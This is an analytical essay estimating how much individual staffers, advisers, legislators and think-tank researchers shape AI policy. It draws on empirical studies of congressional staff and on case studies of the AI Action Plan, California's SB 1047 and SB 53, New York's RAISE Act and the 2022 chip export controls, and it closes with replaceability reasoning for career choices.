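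Equal division is misleading because most staff do not work on legislation. In the Bayesian model, the average mover adds 1.4 bills a quarter, but the median mover would take more than 50 years to add one. A handful of staffers match the average member, who adds about 14 a quarter. An estimate for the graduate should therefore depend heavily on the job she would do.

Kao and Ji estimated how much the same person would produce under different job titles. A legislative assistant or legislative director would add three to four times as many bills as the same person would in a job outside the legislative track, while a chief of staff would add only 0.3 times as many. The estimate for legislative correspondents is imprecise, because some only answer letters while others help with bills. The graduate would probably start as a legislative correspondent, so the study is least informative about the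 job she has been offered.

The low figure for chiefs of staff probably doesn't mean they lack influence. They run the whole office, and a chief who tells three assistants to drop their minor bills and concentrate on one important law would lower the count but might do more to change policy.

Kao and Ji also tested how well one person's skill can substitute for another's. Within a team, staffers are close substitutes, so an office gets about as much from one excellent legislative aide and one weak one as from two good ones. The staff and the member are much poorer substitutes for each other. Under their formula, splitting a fixed amount of skill 19 to 1 instead of equally lowers joint output by about 11 per cent when the split is between two staffers, and by roughly half when it is between a team and its member.

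A staffer who wants to get bills written would therefore produce more with the same skill by working for an effective member. Such openings may be hard to find, because offices seem to have matched staff to members fairly well already. Kao and Ji examined about 10 million possible swaps of legislative staff between offices and found only 897 that would have left both offices better off, assuming that $50,000 worth of interns' time produces one more bill. Because staffers are close substitutes, another person with the same skills could do much of a given staffer's work, but Kao and Ji did not study who else had applied.

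Staff had an effect as soon as they arrived, and it ended in the quarter they left. Kao and Ji conclude that staff contribute through the work itself rather than by making lasting changes to how an office operates. To influence legislation for ten years, a staffer therefore needs to stay in legislative work that long, although any law she helped to pass may long outlast her job.

### Senior staff, junior staff and experience

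If staff carry skills and contacts from one job to the next, two offices that have employed the same person should become more alike. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) tested this in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, using employment records for the Congresses elected from 1996 to 2008. They used the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which combines the number of bills a member sponsors with how far each one gets. Important bills count for more, and the average score is about one.

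When a member's office was linked to another through a shared chief of staff, legislative director or other senior aide, each additional point in the other office's score was associated with a 0.043-point increase in the member's own. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.10, so the association is probably real but small. When Montgomery and Nyhan included policy staff such as legislative assistants, the estimate fell to 0.013, which they could not distinguish from zero.

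Montgomery and Nyhan found no link for junior staff, whom they had included as a placebo test. Junior aides may also prefer to work for similar members, but they should have little effect on how well an office legislates. If this sorting alone explained the resemblance between offices that share senior staff, offices that share junior staff should have resembled each other too. The result therefore strengthens the case that senior staff matter. It is weaker evidence that junior staff don't, because an aide could change a clause in one bill without making two offices alike. A second placebo test, on offices that would later share a senior aide but had not yet done so, was less reassuring. It gave an estimate of 0.027, with an interval wide enough to include the original 0.043. Montgomery and Nyhan accept that sorting may explain part of their result.

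Montgomery and Nyhan also assume that an aide leaves a lasting mark on her old office, whereas Kao and Ji found that her effect disappears when she leaves. Both can be right if the two offices resemble each other because they cooperate after her move. Montgomery and Nyhan describe a congressman who had hired a committee chair's former legislative director and publicly said that the chair would work with him on a bill to protect an area near Seattle. In that case the aide's contacts would matter more than any habits she left behind.

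A change in the House in 1995 was closer to an experiment. Some caucuses, known as legislative service organisations, used House resources to employ full-time staff until the new Republican majority ended the arrangement within days of taking over. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a comparison of these caucuses' leaders with similar members of their own parties, before and after the change. The leaders became less effective. Those of the Democratic Study Group, for example, had been better than other Democrats at moving bills out of committee, but they lost most of that advantage.

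Sorting is less of a concern with this evidence because the staff did not choose to leave. But the caucuses also lost office space and administrative services at the same time, and some lost an entire research operation. The comparison therefore suggests that a team and its resources are valuable, but the graduate can't use it to estimate what one member contributed.

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, compared the total years that each member's legislative staff had worked in Congress with the member's effectiveness score from 1997 to 2013. On average, members whose staff had more experience scored slightly higher, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Larger staffs and higher spending on staff made no clear difference.

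Two groups, committee chairs and newer members, did better with experienced staff. For chairs, about seven and a half more years of combined staff experience was associated with one extra point on the score, which is as much as the average member scores in total. For first-term members, five more years was associated with a score about 11 per cent higher, although the interval runs from just above zero to 21 per cent. The benefit continued into the second term and then faded. Crosson and colleagues suggest that aides can make up for what a new member doesn't know, and that a chair has the power to use the aides' knowledge.

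These differences are plausible but uncertain. When the average effect is unclear, dividing members into groups gives more chances of finding a strong result by luck. Each member has only one first term, so the comparison among new members is between different people, and those who arrive determined to legislate may both hire veterans and work harder on their bills. Kao and Ji, who estimated individual contributions directly, found no clear gain from a staffer's own years in Congress.

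For the graduate, this evidence favours an office with a new member or a committee chair, but only once she has experience to offer, and she has none yet. Crosson and colleagues also found that members did better when their longest-serving legislative aide had worked in Congress for longer, which suggests that she might contribute more after staying for some time than when she first arrives.

### Whether staff change what bills say

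An aide can raise an office's output without changing its political position. Kao and Ji therefore also estimated the ideology of each office's bills, using a standard political-science scale based on recorded votes. They modelled an office's position as a weighted average of its member's and staff's positions, giving more weight to those who produced more bills.

On the main left–right dimension, members accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap between offices. Within each party, the estimated staff share was minus 22 per cent. A negative share means that staff narrowed the gap, so members at the extremes of their party would have produced more extreme bills without their aides. Kao and Ji suggest that staff have more freedom to be moderate because they don't face voters.

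The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The scale locates the point that divides a bill's supporters from its opponents, which may differ from the bill's own position. When Kao and Ji estimated the bill's own position from its co-sponsors, the staff share within parties shrank to minus 4 per cent, with an interval that includes zero. Their estimates of Democratic members' ideology as bill writers also did not correlate with how those members voted on the left–right scale. It seems safer to conclude that staff have little effect on how partisan a bill is than that they moderate it.

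Staff accounted for 78 per cent of the gap on a second dimension of the same scale, which is unrelated to the left–right divide. This could be encouraging for someone working on technical questions about AI on which the parties have not yet taken positions. But scholars have struggled to say what the second dimension represents, and the study does not place AI bills on it.

Montgomery and Nyhan found that offices that shared senior or policy staff voted very slightly more alike than party and district would predict. Sharing senior staff alone made no detectable difference. This fits a division of labour in which senior aides negotiate while policy aides advise on hundreds of obscure votes. However, the placebo test for voting was too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the one they found, and they accept that at least part of the resemblance arises because people choose like-minded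 employers. These findings offer little encouragement to a staffer who hopes to change her boss's vote on a prominent AI bill.

### What former staff can sell

Many staff become lobbyists, and what clients pay them is indirect evidence of what their connections are worth. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for access to that senator, which supports the view of staff as extensions of their employers. However, the lobbyists kept most of their revenue, some of which may have been payment for expertise or for other contacts.

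Revenue is a poor measure of influence, since a client may pay for a meeting that changes nothing. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) looked at who got their way on a sample of issues in Washington. The side with more former officials lobbying for it won 63 per cent of the time, and the side with more high-level allies in government won 78 per cent. If these advantages made no difference, we would expect each side to win about half the time.

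The higher figure is for people who were still in government, which gives some support for taking a government job. But neither figure measures the effect of adding one person. Senior officials may join a side because it is already winning, and organisations with a good chance of success may be more willing to pay for well-connected lobbyists. Even if the whole 13-point difference between 63 and 50 per cent were caused by having more former officials than the other side, one extra person rarely changes which side has more.

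The fall of 24 per cent also matters for the graduate's career capital. Part of the value of the contacts she would make by working for a senator would last only while the senator stayed in office.

### Officials who carry out policy

Outside legislatures, researchers can sometimes observe an official's results directly. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia. They compared the prices different buyers paid for the same narrowly defined items and attributed 39 per cent of the variation to the officials and organisations managing the purchases. The buyers who paid less also did better on other measures of spending quality.

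The published figure of 39 per cent covers officials and their organisations together, so it is not an estimate of what individuals achieve on their own. The figure also changed as the work progressed. A draft by Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2018) put the share at 60 per cent, and another version, by Best, Szakonyi and Hjort, put it at just over 40 per cent. The versions covered different years and measured performance differently.

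The study's finding about a specific policy may be more useful for AI policy than its headline number. Russia gave domestic suppliers a preference when they bid for contracts. Best and colleagues found that this rule substantially improved procurement where ineffective officials applied it, but not where effective ones did. The effect of a rule can therefore depend on who carries it out. If that holds for export controls on chips, the people applying them at the Bureau of Industry and Security could matter a great deal, even if they had no part in passing the law.

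Officials' effects are unusually easy to measure in procurement, because officials make thousands of similar purchases, each with a price. An official who evaluates advanced AI models may make a few important judgements a year, with no agreed measure of whether they were right. A result from Russian purchasing offices also may not hold in an American agency or a British ministry.

### What carries over to AI policy

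None of these studies measures AI policy. The House payroll data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they average over every subject on which members write bills. The studies do support the general claim that people below the top can change what a legislature produces. If C were zero for every staff job, the jumps in output when staff move and the losses of the caucus leaders in 1995 would be hard to explain.

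These studies are much less help in estimating the size of C. A difference of half a percentage point in C could decide which of the graduate's two offers is better. A staffer who adds two bills a quarter might raise the chance of an AI testing law by two percentage points, or not at all if her bills are unrelated to AI. Most bills die in committee, so even ten more AI bills could leave the law unchanged. Conversely, a staffer who spends a year getting one audit requirement into a defence bill would add almost nothing to her office's bill count.

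The Legislative Effectiveness Score, which weights bills by importance, should be a better measure, but the estimated staff share depends on the method. Kao and Ji report roughly 40 per cent from the basic regression, 29 per cent from the Bayesian model and 50 to 60 per cent from the event study. An appendix table gives only 14 per cent for important bills, with an interval that includes zero. The 49 per cent share for bills introduced is the most precise estimate, but it is weak evidence about major AI laws because bills introduced are the least relevant output.

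The studies also leave out many of the people who may matter most. 80,000 Hours based its case for congressional work largely on stories about appropriations committee staff, but Kao and Ji studied only personal staff in the House, as did Montgomery and Nyhan. Montgomery and Nyhan could not link committee aides to particular members, though they call these aides "unquestionably important players". That leaves the Senate, the White House and think tanks without comparable estimates. In the state legislatures of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, a central office assigns each aide to several House members, so an aide there may have less chance to win a member's trust than one in Washington.

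Staff may have a larger effect in AI than in the average field. Montgomery and Nyhan argue that members may rely more on staff when a proposal is obscure or technical, and many AI bills are both. The closest evidence by subject is Kirshenbaum's *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (2024), a study of senior aides of both parties working on federal science policy. It describes congressional staff as "critical influencers" who connect members with knowledge, draft legislation and make recommendations. But people are poor judges of their own importance, and an account of what aides do can't show what would have happened without them. Companies and outside experts also offer advice on technical subjects, which may leave less for any one aide to add.

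A mover study of AI staff could test this in principle, but there are probably too few such staff. When Montgomery and Nyhan tried to build separate networks for the most common policy specialties, they found only a handful of shared staff in each Congress, too few to analyse. AI specialists would be even scarcer. For now, estimating one person's contribution to a particular AI law requires going through the drafts, meetings and testimony behind it.

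## Tracing who shaped particular AI policies

Process tracing means reconstructing the chain of causes behind one decision from documents, timing and testimony. It suits laws because each one passes only once, and there is no second California where the same bill went ahead without its author. Charities that lobby governments use the method to find out whether their campaigns worked. Under Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for reviewing the charity's own campaigns, an evaluator lists several explanations for a policy change, works out what evidence each would have left, and then looks for it. An analyst can trace one person's part in an AI policy in much the same way:

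1. Date the decision. Nobody can have influenced a clause after it was final, and someone who arrived late can have influenced only the last changes.
2. List everyone who could have changed it, including those with formal powers, such as a veto, and those with informal ones, such as control of the draft.
3. Compare successive versions to find text or choices that one person introduced.
4. Look for evidence that would be surprising if that person had not mattered. Oxfam GB calls the clearest kind a "signature", for example when an official document repeats a campaign's own wording.
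5. Ask opponents as well as allies, and people who took no part.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group advises evaluators to specify the traces they expect and then to raise or lower their confidence according to Bayesian logic. In other words, a piece of evidence counts for more the likelier it is under one explanation than under the others. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent belief that a think-tank researcher got an audit requirement into a bill. With invented numbers, four kinds of evidence would change that belief as follows:

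| Evidence | Chance of finding it if she caused the change | Chance if she did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She spoke to the drafters before the clause appeared | 98% | 40% | 38% | 1% |
| The clause repeats her wording | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| An ally says she was essential | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| An opponent blames her for the clause | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

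Contact with a policy's drafters can't confirm that a person influenced it, because many people talk to drafters, but a lack of any contact nearly rules that influence out. Wording copied from the person's work is close to proof of influence. Drafters usually rewrite what they borrow, though, so the absence of copied wording means little. Praise from an ally hardly changes the estimate.

The analyst can combine these updates only if the pieces of evidence are independent. An opponent's account adds nothing if the opponent learned about her role from her interview. A belief of 88 per cent is only the probability that she mattered at all, so to estimate C, the analyst must also judge how likely the requirement would have been without her.

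### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to produce a plan for American leadership in AI within 180 days. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists the plan's official authors as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Dean Ball, a think-tank writer on AI policy, is not among them. He joined OSTP in mid-April, MeriTalk reported, and announced his departure on 11 August, less than three weeks after the plan came out.

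Ball influenced the plan's more than 90 recommendations, but he had almost no influence on whether there would be a plan, because the president had already ordered one. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. OSTP has no power over agencies' budgets, but when two agencies wanted conflicting changes, the person with the draft chose between them.

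Ball also designed the review. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it and others under the same objective, which produced between 20 and 40 parallel negotiations. White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication, while agencies saw it at the last minute and were asked to approve only their own parts. He wanted to avoid leaks and stop officials across the government from commenting on everything. This is good evidence of influence because it was a specific choice that reduced the number of people who could object to any one recommendation.

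The timing partly supports his account. Ball told Statecraft that the late-April draft was about 75 per cent similar to the published plan. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast, he dated the complete first draft to the end of April or early May, when he had been in the job for two or three weeks. He attributes the speed to having done most of his research before he joined. Colleagues may also have already prepared some of the material, because OSTP had been responsible for the plan since January.

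Ball's critics give him at least as much credit as he gives himself. In a hostile profile, *Dean Ball*, the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to industry, calls him the plan's primary author and the main architect of two executive orders, one on permits for data centres and one on exports of American AI. The group has no reason to flatter him, but it has a reason to emphasise his role because he now works for OpenAI, and it may have relied on interviews he gave.

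Similarities between a person's writing and a policy are limited evidence that the person shaped it. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay Ball published in Hyperdimensional after the 2024 election, attacked the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework for mixing technical risks with equity and the environment. The plan later urged the institute to drop references to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. But almost any drafter working for this president might have included the same instruction. Ball's essay also reports that many Republicans already saw AI safety as a progressive cause.

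Other people set the limits on Ball's work. The president supplied the goal of American dominance in AI, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, on the day the plan was published, that it "would be far weaker" without the agencies' input. Zvi, a sympathetic commentator, praised the plan's attention to detail in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* but doubted that the people approving it would have accepted a much better one.

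Ball's account of what he failed to get into the plan has also changed. In August 2025 he told Frazier and colleagues that nothing he had "deeply, deeply cared about and pushed for" was missing. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he regretted leaving out case studies of AI adoption in hospitals and the veterans' health system, which he had been "really passionate" about, and blamed a lack of time. He also said the plan contained relatively little on AI governance, a large part of his own work, partly because of what the administration would accept then. Both accounts can be true if he never pushed for these things, but the later one suggests he achieved less of his own agenda.

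A person can also shape a plan without changing what the government does. The recommendations were not binding, and Ball left partly because he thought others would be better at carrying them out. In 2026 he estimated that the government had completed 30 to 40 per cent of the items, but outsiders can't check this because some of the work is classified. According to Ball, career officials and lower-level appointees used the plan, while cabinet-level officials were reacting to events. He complained that cabinet-level officials had imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, contrary to the plan's aim of spreading American AI abroad.

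### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are outside groups that back it. State senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. SB 1047 would have required large AI developers to conduct safety tests and made them liable for some harms.

Part of the idea for SB 1047 may have come from a private citizen. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a woman who hadn't realised that states had senators and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to meet State Senator Scott Wiener. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart. The rest of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it gives only one side. The account shows that she had access to Wiener before the bill existed. To judge whether she influenced it, we would need to know who else was talking to him at the time and what he had already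 decided.

SB 1047 passed the legislature comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Tech Policy Press, he wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the most advanced models. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and much of the industry had opposed it. OpenAI paid one firm $107,750 in 2024 to lobby on AI legislation that included SB 1047, according to the Revolving Door Project. That sum is small for the company, and we can't tell from it whether the lobbying changed Newsom's mind. The veto shows that Wiener, his staff and the sponsors could persuade the legislature without getting the bill signed into law.

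Newsom then convened a group of AI experts to advise on regulation. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the responses without attributing them to individuals, so an outside researcher whose response changed the report would have trouble proving it.

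Senator Scott Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. A press release from his office, *What They Are Saying*, described the bill as enacting the experts' recommendations. His office had an incentive to say so, because the governor who had appointed the experts was then deciding whether to sign the bill. *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gives some independent support, saying that the experts helped lay the groundwork for SB 53. But one part of the bill points to Wiener instead. SB 53 revived a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, from his earlier bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

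It is much harder to find out who wrote the final terms. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, and withheld assessments of internally used models from the public. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Gizmodo, citing Politico, attributes one reduction in disclosure partly to requests from the tech industry.

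The San Francisco Public Press tried to trace these changes. It found that the bill came out of a committee weaker on 29 August and had dozens more deletions and additions by 5 September. Wiener's communications director said the talks involved the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. On 17 September, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff did not say who made individual edits. One of his aides may have saved or lost an important clause, but the public record does not show which one.

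Participants also disagreed about who deserved credit. On the day Newsom signed the law, the California governor's office (2025) published a statement in which Wiener thanked him for convening the experts and helping to refine the bill. Economic Security California Action, one of the three sponsors, described the signing in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) as the end of a multi-year campaign it had led with Wiener and two other groups. Each statement served its author's interests, since Wiener would need the governor's signature on future bills and an advocacy group needs to show its donors results.

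The two bills can be roughly compared because Wiener carried both and some of the same groups campaigned for them. His skill and persistence may have been necessary for SB 53, but they can't explain why it became law when SB 1047 had not. SB 53 required less of companies, and the governor had commissioned advice that he could cite in its favour. KQED reported that Anthropic had become the first large AI company to endorse it, though only days before the final vote. AI had also changed. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, and Wiblin attributes this to the new capabilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So at least one opponent changed sides for a reason that didn't come from Wiener.

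The evidence is strong that Wiener put frontier AI on the legislature's agenda twice and accepted the compromises needed for the second bill. It also supports the view that Newsom played a large role, since he could have stopped either bill and did stop one. There is little evidence beyond claims for what the sponsors and Wiener's staff each contributed.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same reduction as in California.

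The two sponsors got a bill through the legislature, which most legislators with an AI bill never do. But Hochul had the power to insist on changes, and California had supplied a template less than three months earlier. Someone estimating Bores's influence should therefore compare the final law with the bill he first wanted, rather than credit him with every provision that survived.

Bores then ran for Congress. A political group funded by investors in OpenAI and angered by his AI legislation spent more than $7 million on advertisements against him, according to Newsday (2026). This spending is weak evidence about his part in the RAISE Act. His opponents presumably believed that he mattered, but the spending reflects what they feared he would do in Washington, and perhaps a wish to warn other legislators. It also raised his profile. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*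 (2026) reports that he became nationally known as the top target of Leading the Future, an industry super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that has raised over $100 million.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led him by 39 per cent to 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his win was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation. According to City & State (2026), super PACs linked to Anthropic and one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent around $18 million supporting Bores, compared with roughly $8 million spent against him.

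That $18 million clearly failed to get its donors the champion of AI regulation they wanted in Congress. Fortune (2026) counted more than $50 million spent by AI-related super PACs on the 2026 elections, and concluded that across 35 contests AI companies were "getting very little in return". Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told the magazine it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. Even in New York, the money may have had some effect, because Bores might have lost by more without it and the two sides' advertising may have partly cancelled out. But neither side reliably changed policy with its large budget.

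### The 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. 80,000 Hours notes that during Trump's first term, the government had mainly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration moved to restricting whole categories of technology, and an analyst would want to trace who shaped that choice.

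Several people connected with CSET are plausible candidates. Saif Khan wrote in favour of tighter controls on chipmaking equipment while at CSET, then joined the staff of the National Security Council. Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, led the council's work on technology. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, also advised the president on technology, but he left the White House in July 2022 to run the research organisation RAND. He could have shaped the policy's direction, but officials settled the final text after he left.

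These careers pass the test of contact in the earlier table because people with relevant ideas worked in the right place beforehand. But we would expect the same if senior officials had already decided to restrict China's access to chips and then hired specialists to work out the details. Stronger evidence would be a dated memo in which an analyst proposed a rule officials had not considered, or a technical threshold in the regulation that matched one in an earlier paper.

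Ball told Statecraft that, according to public accounts and what he had heard privately, White House staff "very heavily influenced" the Biden administration's controls on AI chips. He is a useful witness because he served in the other party's administration, but he was not in government in 2022 and was describing the controls in general. He attributes influence to the White House as well as the Commerce Department but does not identify the individuals responsible, and much of the relevant record may stay classified for years.

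Oxfam GB's protocol allows for an inconclusive result, which is what this evidence supports for the chip controls. CSET's analysts may have had more influence on AI policy than anyone else discussed here. But when 80,000 Hours uses CSET as a model for other think tanks, it relies on a causal link that the public evidence does not establish.

### Missing failures and generous memories

Governments adopted all four policies in some form, which is a large part of why people have written about them. Drawing conclusions only from such cases leads to survivorship bias. Someone who studies only successful laws will find that nearly all had a determined sponsor and well-informed staff. But many failed bills probably had both too, so the pattern can't show that either one raises a bill's chances of passing.

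Oxfam GB reduces selection bias by reviewing a random sample of finished or mature projects each year. An analyst could do the same with AI bills. Legislatures passed about one in ten of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's count for 2025, so a random sample of 20 would include about two that passed. Tracing all 20 would take far more work than recounting how SB 53 passed, but it would show how often bills with capable sponsors fail.

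Money and formal power don't protect an effort from failure either. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and failed, according to Gizmodo. Staff spent months on the moratorium with the president's support, but their work didn't produce a law. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the idea hadn't seemed right to many people in his own party.

How an analyst classifies a failure can also depend on when they judge it. In October 2024, just after the veto, SB 1047 looked like wasted work. A year later it looked like the first stage of SB 53, because the veto had led to the expert group. Supporters of almost any failed bill can say it helped a later one, but the claim is convincing for SB 1047 because Newsom announced the group in his veto message.

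Participants' own accounts add a separate bias, because people remember their own work better than other people's. Institutions also exaggerate. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared governments' claims about three public consultations on AI with the documents that followed. Colombia's government said that citizens' comments had "improved" its AI roadmap, but it published the final version only six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. A US agency said it had listened to concerns about open AI models, but didn't show how they had affected its report. Australia's government supported its claims better by linking particular concerns to particular measures, such as a temporary expert group to design safeguards.

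Congressional aides and civil servants often can't claim credit in public, and Ball warned that much of a White House adviser's influence is invisible. Analysts who rely on named authors and press interviews will tend to give too much credit to politicians and to former officials who are free to talk, and too little to staff who stay in their jobs.

### Drafters, sponsors, advisers and outside experts

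These cases are few and were chosen for their prominence, so any conclusion about roles is tentative. They suggest that a document's drafter has the most influence when someone more powerful has already decided to produce it. Ball could choose among agencies' requests and decide who saw which pages, but could not add subjects his superiors would have refused. In the terms used earlier, C was close to zero for the plan's existence and possibly large for individual recommendations.

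For a bill's sponsor, the pattern is nearly the reverse. California didn't have to regulate frontier AI in 2025, and if no other legislator would have taken up the subject, Wiener accounted for most of SB 53's chance of existing. He could have raised that chance by tens of percentage points, compared with the two points we assumed for an influential congressional staffer. The governor was just as necessary, though, so they can't both take full credit for the law. Wiener and Bores also had much less control over the final terms, because each needed a governor to agree to sign the bill.

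Advisers seem to matter when they are close to the person who can block a policy. Newsom had vetoed one bill, and his experts gave him a basis for signing another. In the White House, Ball found that his exact rank hardly mattered below the most senior level, and that being useful on a technical subject got him into meetings. He had little time to develop new ideas there and advised others to arrive with theirs "fully baked". That is good advice for a short appointment like his, but a career official with ten years in the same agency may have more time to work on a problem.

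Outside experts had the clearest effect when an official had asked for their help. Newsom's group was small and could reach the governor directly. By contrast, Just Security reported that the Action Plan drew more than 10,000 comments, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks. Ball said that a few were extremely useful, singling out specific, practical proposals on power for data centres. His own earlier essays were also outside advice, until Kratsios brought him into government and he could write the recommendations himself. For the graduate, the think-tank job looks better if officials are likely to consult or hire her than if she would be sending them reports they had not asked for.

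## Allowing for what would have happened anyway

If Dean Ball had stayed at his think tank, someone else would have drafted the AI Action Plan. If Scott Wiener had never written SB 53, California might still have regulated frontier AI, perhaps years later or with weaker rules. An estimate of career impact has to allow for who else would have had the job and what they would have done in it. It also has to allow for whether the policy would have passed anyway. In the five-factor product, R makes the first adjustment, while C and V have to make the second.

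### The gap to the runner-up

Replaceability is the extent to which the next-best candidate would have achieved the same thing in the same job. On the simplest view, a person's influence is the difference between what she achieves and what that candidate would have achieved. If the graduate would raise a testing law's chances by two percentage points and the runner-up would raise them by 1.5, she adds half a point. That is a quarter of her two-point effect, so R is 0.25.

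80,000 Hours used this argument in its early years. It asked readers to imagine a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but whose job another surgeon would otherwise have taken, so that the first surgeon's true contribution is less than 100 lives. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation apologised for sometimes having implied that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. People had used the argument to dismiss jobs at good nonprofits and to excuse harmful ones in finance. But the argument shows only that the true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Even if only half the impact remains, a large benefit or harm is still large. 80,000 Hours also worried that it had put people off working at high-impact organisations, including its own. Because 80,000 Hours recruits staff and gives career advice,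 the new view serves its interests, though the reasons for the view don't depend on that.

One reason is that the runner-up may be much worse. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated pools of applicants. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two candidates shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail like the distribution of incomes, the gap can grow, so a larger pool of applicants might make the winner harder to replace.

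That result is about the absolute gap, but R is a fraction. Suppose the logarithm of ability has a standard deviation of one. The runner-up would then typically achieve about 58 per cent as much as the winner in a pool of ten, 70 per cent in a pool of 100 and 74 per cent in a pool of 1,000. R falls from 0.42 to 0.26 because the winner's output grows faster than the gap. So the winner of a large competition should have a higher C and a slightly lower R, and raising both because the competition was tough counts the same advantage twice.

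Employers also misjudge candidates. When 80,000 Hours added errors to the model, so that an employer's assessment typically ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 times a candidate's true productivity, the gap shrank. If an employer chose at random, the expected gap would be zero. The gap narrows further because people who would be terrible at a job rarely apply, and neither do people who could get a more senior one.

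If a fellowship takes ten people and one declines, the eleventh candidate gets the place, so each fellow should compare herself with the eleventh. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. The best fellow may therefore be hard to replace, while the tenth may add almost nothing over the eleventh.

Nobody has shown which distribution fits policy jobs. 80,000 Hours cites some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine. In research, though, it suspects that a few people do far better than the rest. The British civil servant who divided the budget among 25,000 policy staff thought that some junior officials were two to five times as effective as others, but that competence varied less in powerful posts. If so, R tends to be lowest where C is highest. However, the official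 added that small differences in talent can have large effects at the top.

### Unfilled posts and displaced candidates

If nobody else would have filled the post, there is no runner-up's impact to subtract. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay by someone who works in policy, suggests this is most likely in jobs that need a rare skill such as machine learning, in emergencies when only people with security clearance can start at once, and in jobs that few people want. Usually, though, the office would have found someone eventually. If that would have taken three months for a two-year post, the graduate is irreplaceable for an eighth of her time there, which matters little unless the important vote falls in those months. Colleagues may also have covered some of the work in the meantime, since people in the same office can do much of each other's work.

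The person who would otherwise have taken the job now does something else. The essay describes a software developer who joins one charity, leaving the runner-up free to join a second, whose own runner-up joins a third. To estimate the effect of this displacement chain, we add up the change in impact at each job. Suppose the graduate would achieve 10 units of impact in the congressional office and the runner-up would achieve 8. The runner-up instead joins an agency and achieves 6, where a third candidate would have achieved 5. The third candidate takes a job in a state legislature that would have stayed empty, and achieves 3. The graduate's decision has added 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 units, three times the simple gap. If the third candidate had left AI policy instead, the total would be only 3 units, so the end of the chain can matter as much as the gap at the start.

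This reasoning was the next step in the organisation's change of view. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) argued that comparing the world with and without one person becomes more complicated in a community whose members respond to each other's choices. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives a formula for Amy, who takes an opportunity that Bob might have taken:

Amy's impact = value of the opportunity − the part that would have happened anyway + value of what Bob does instead

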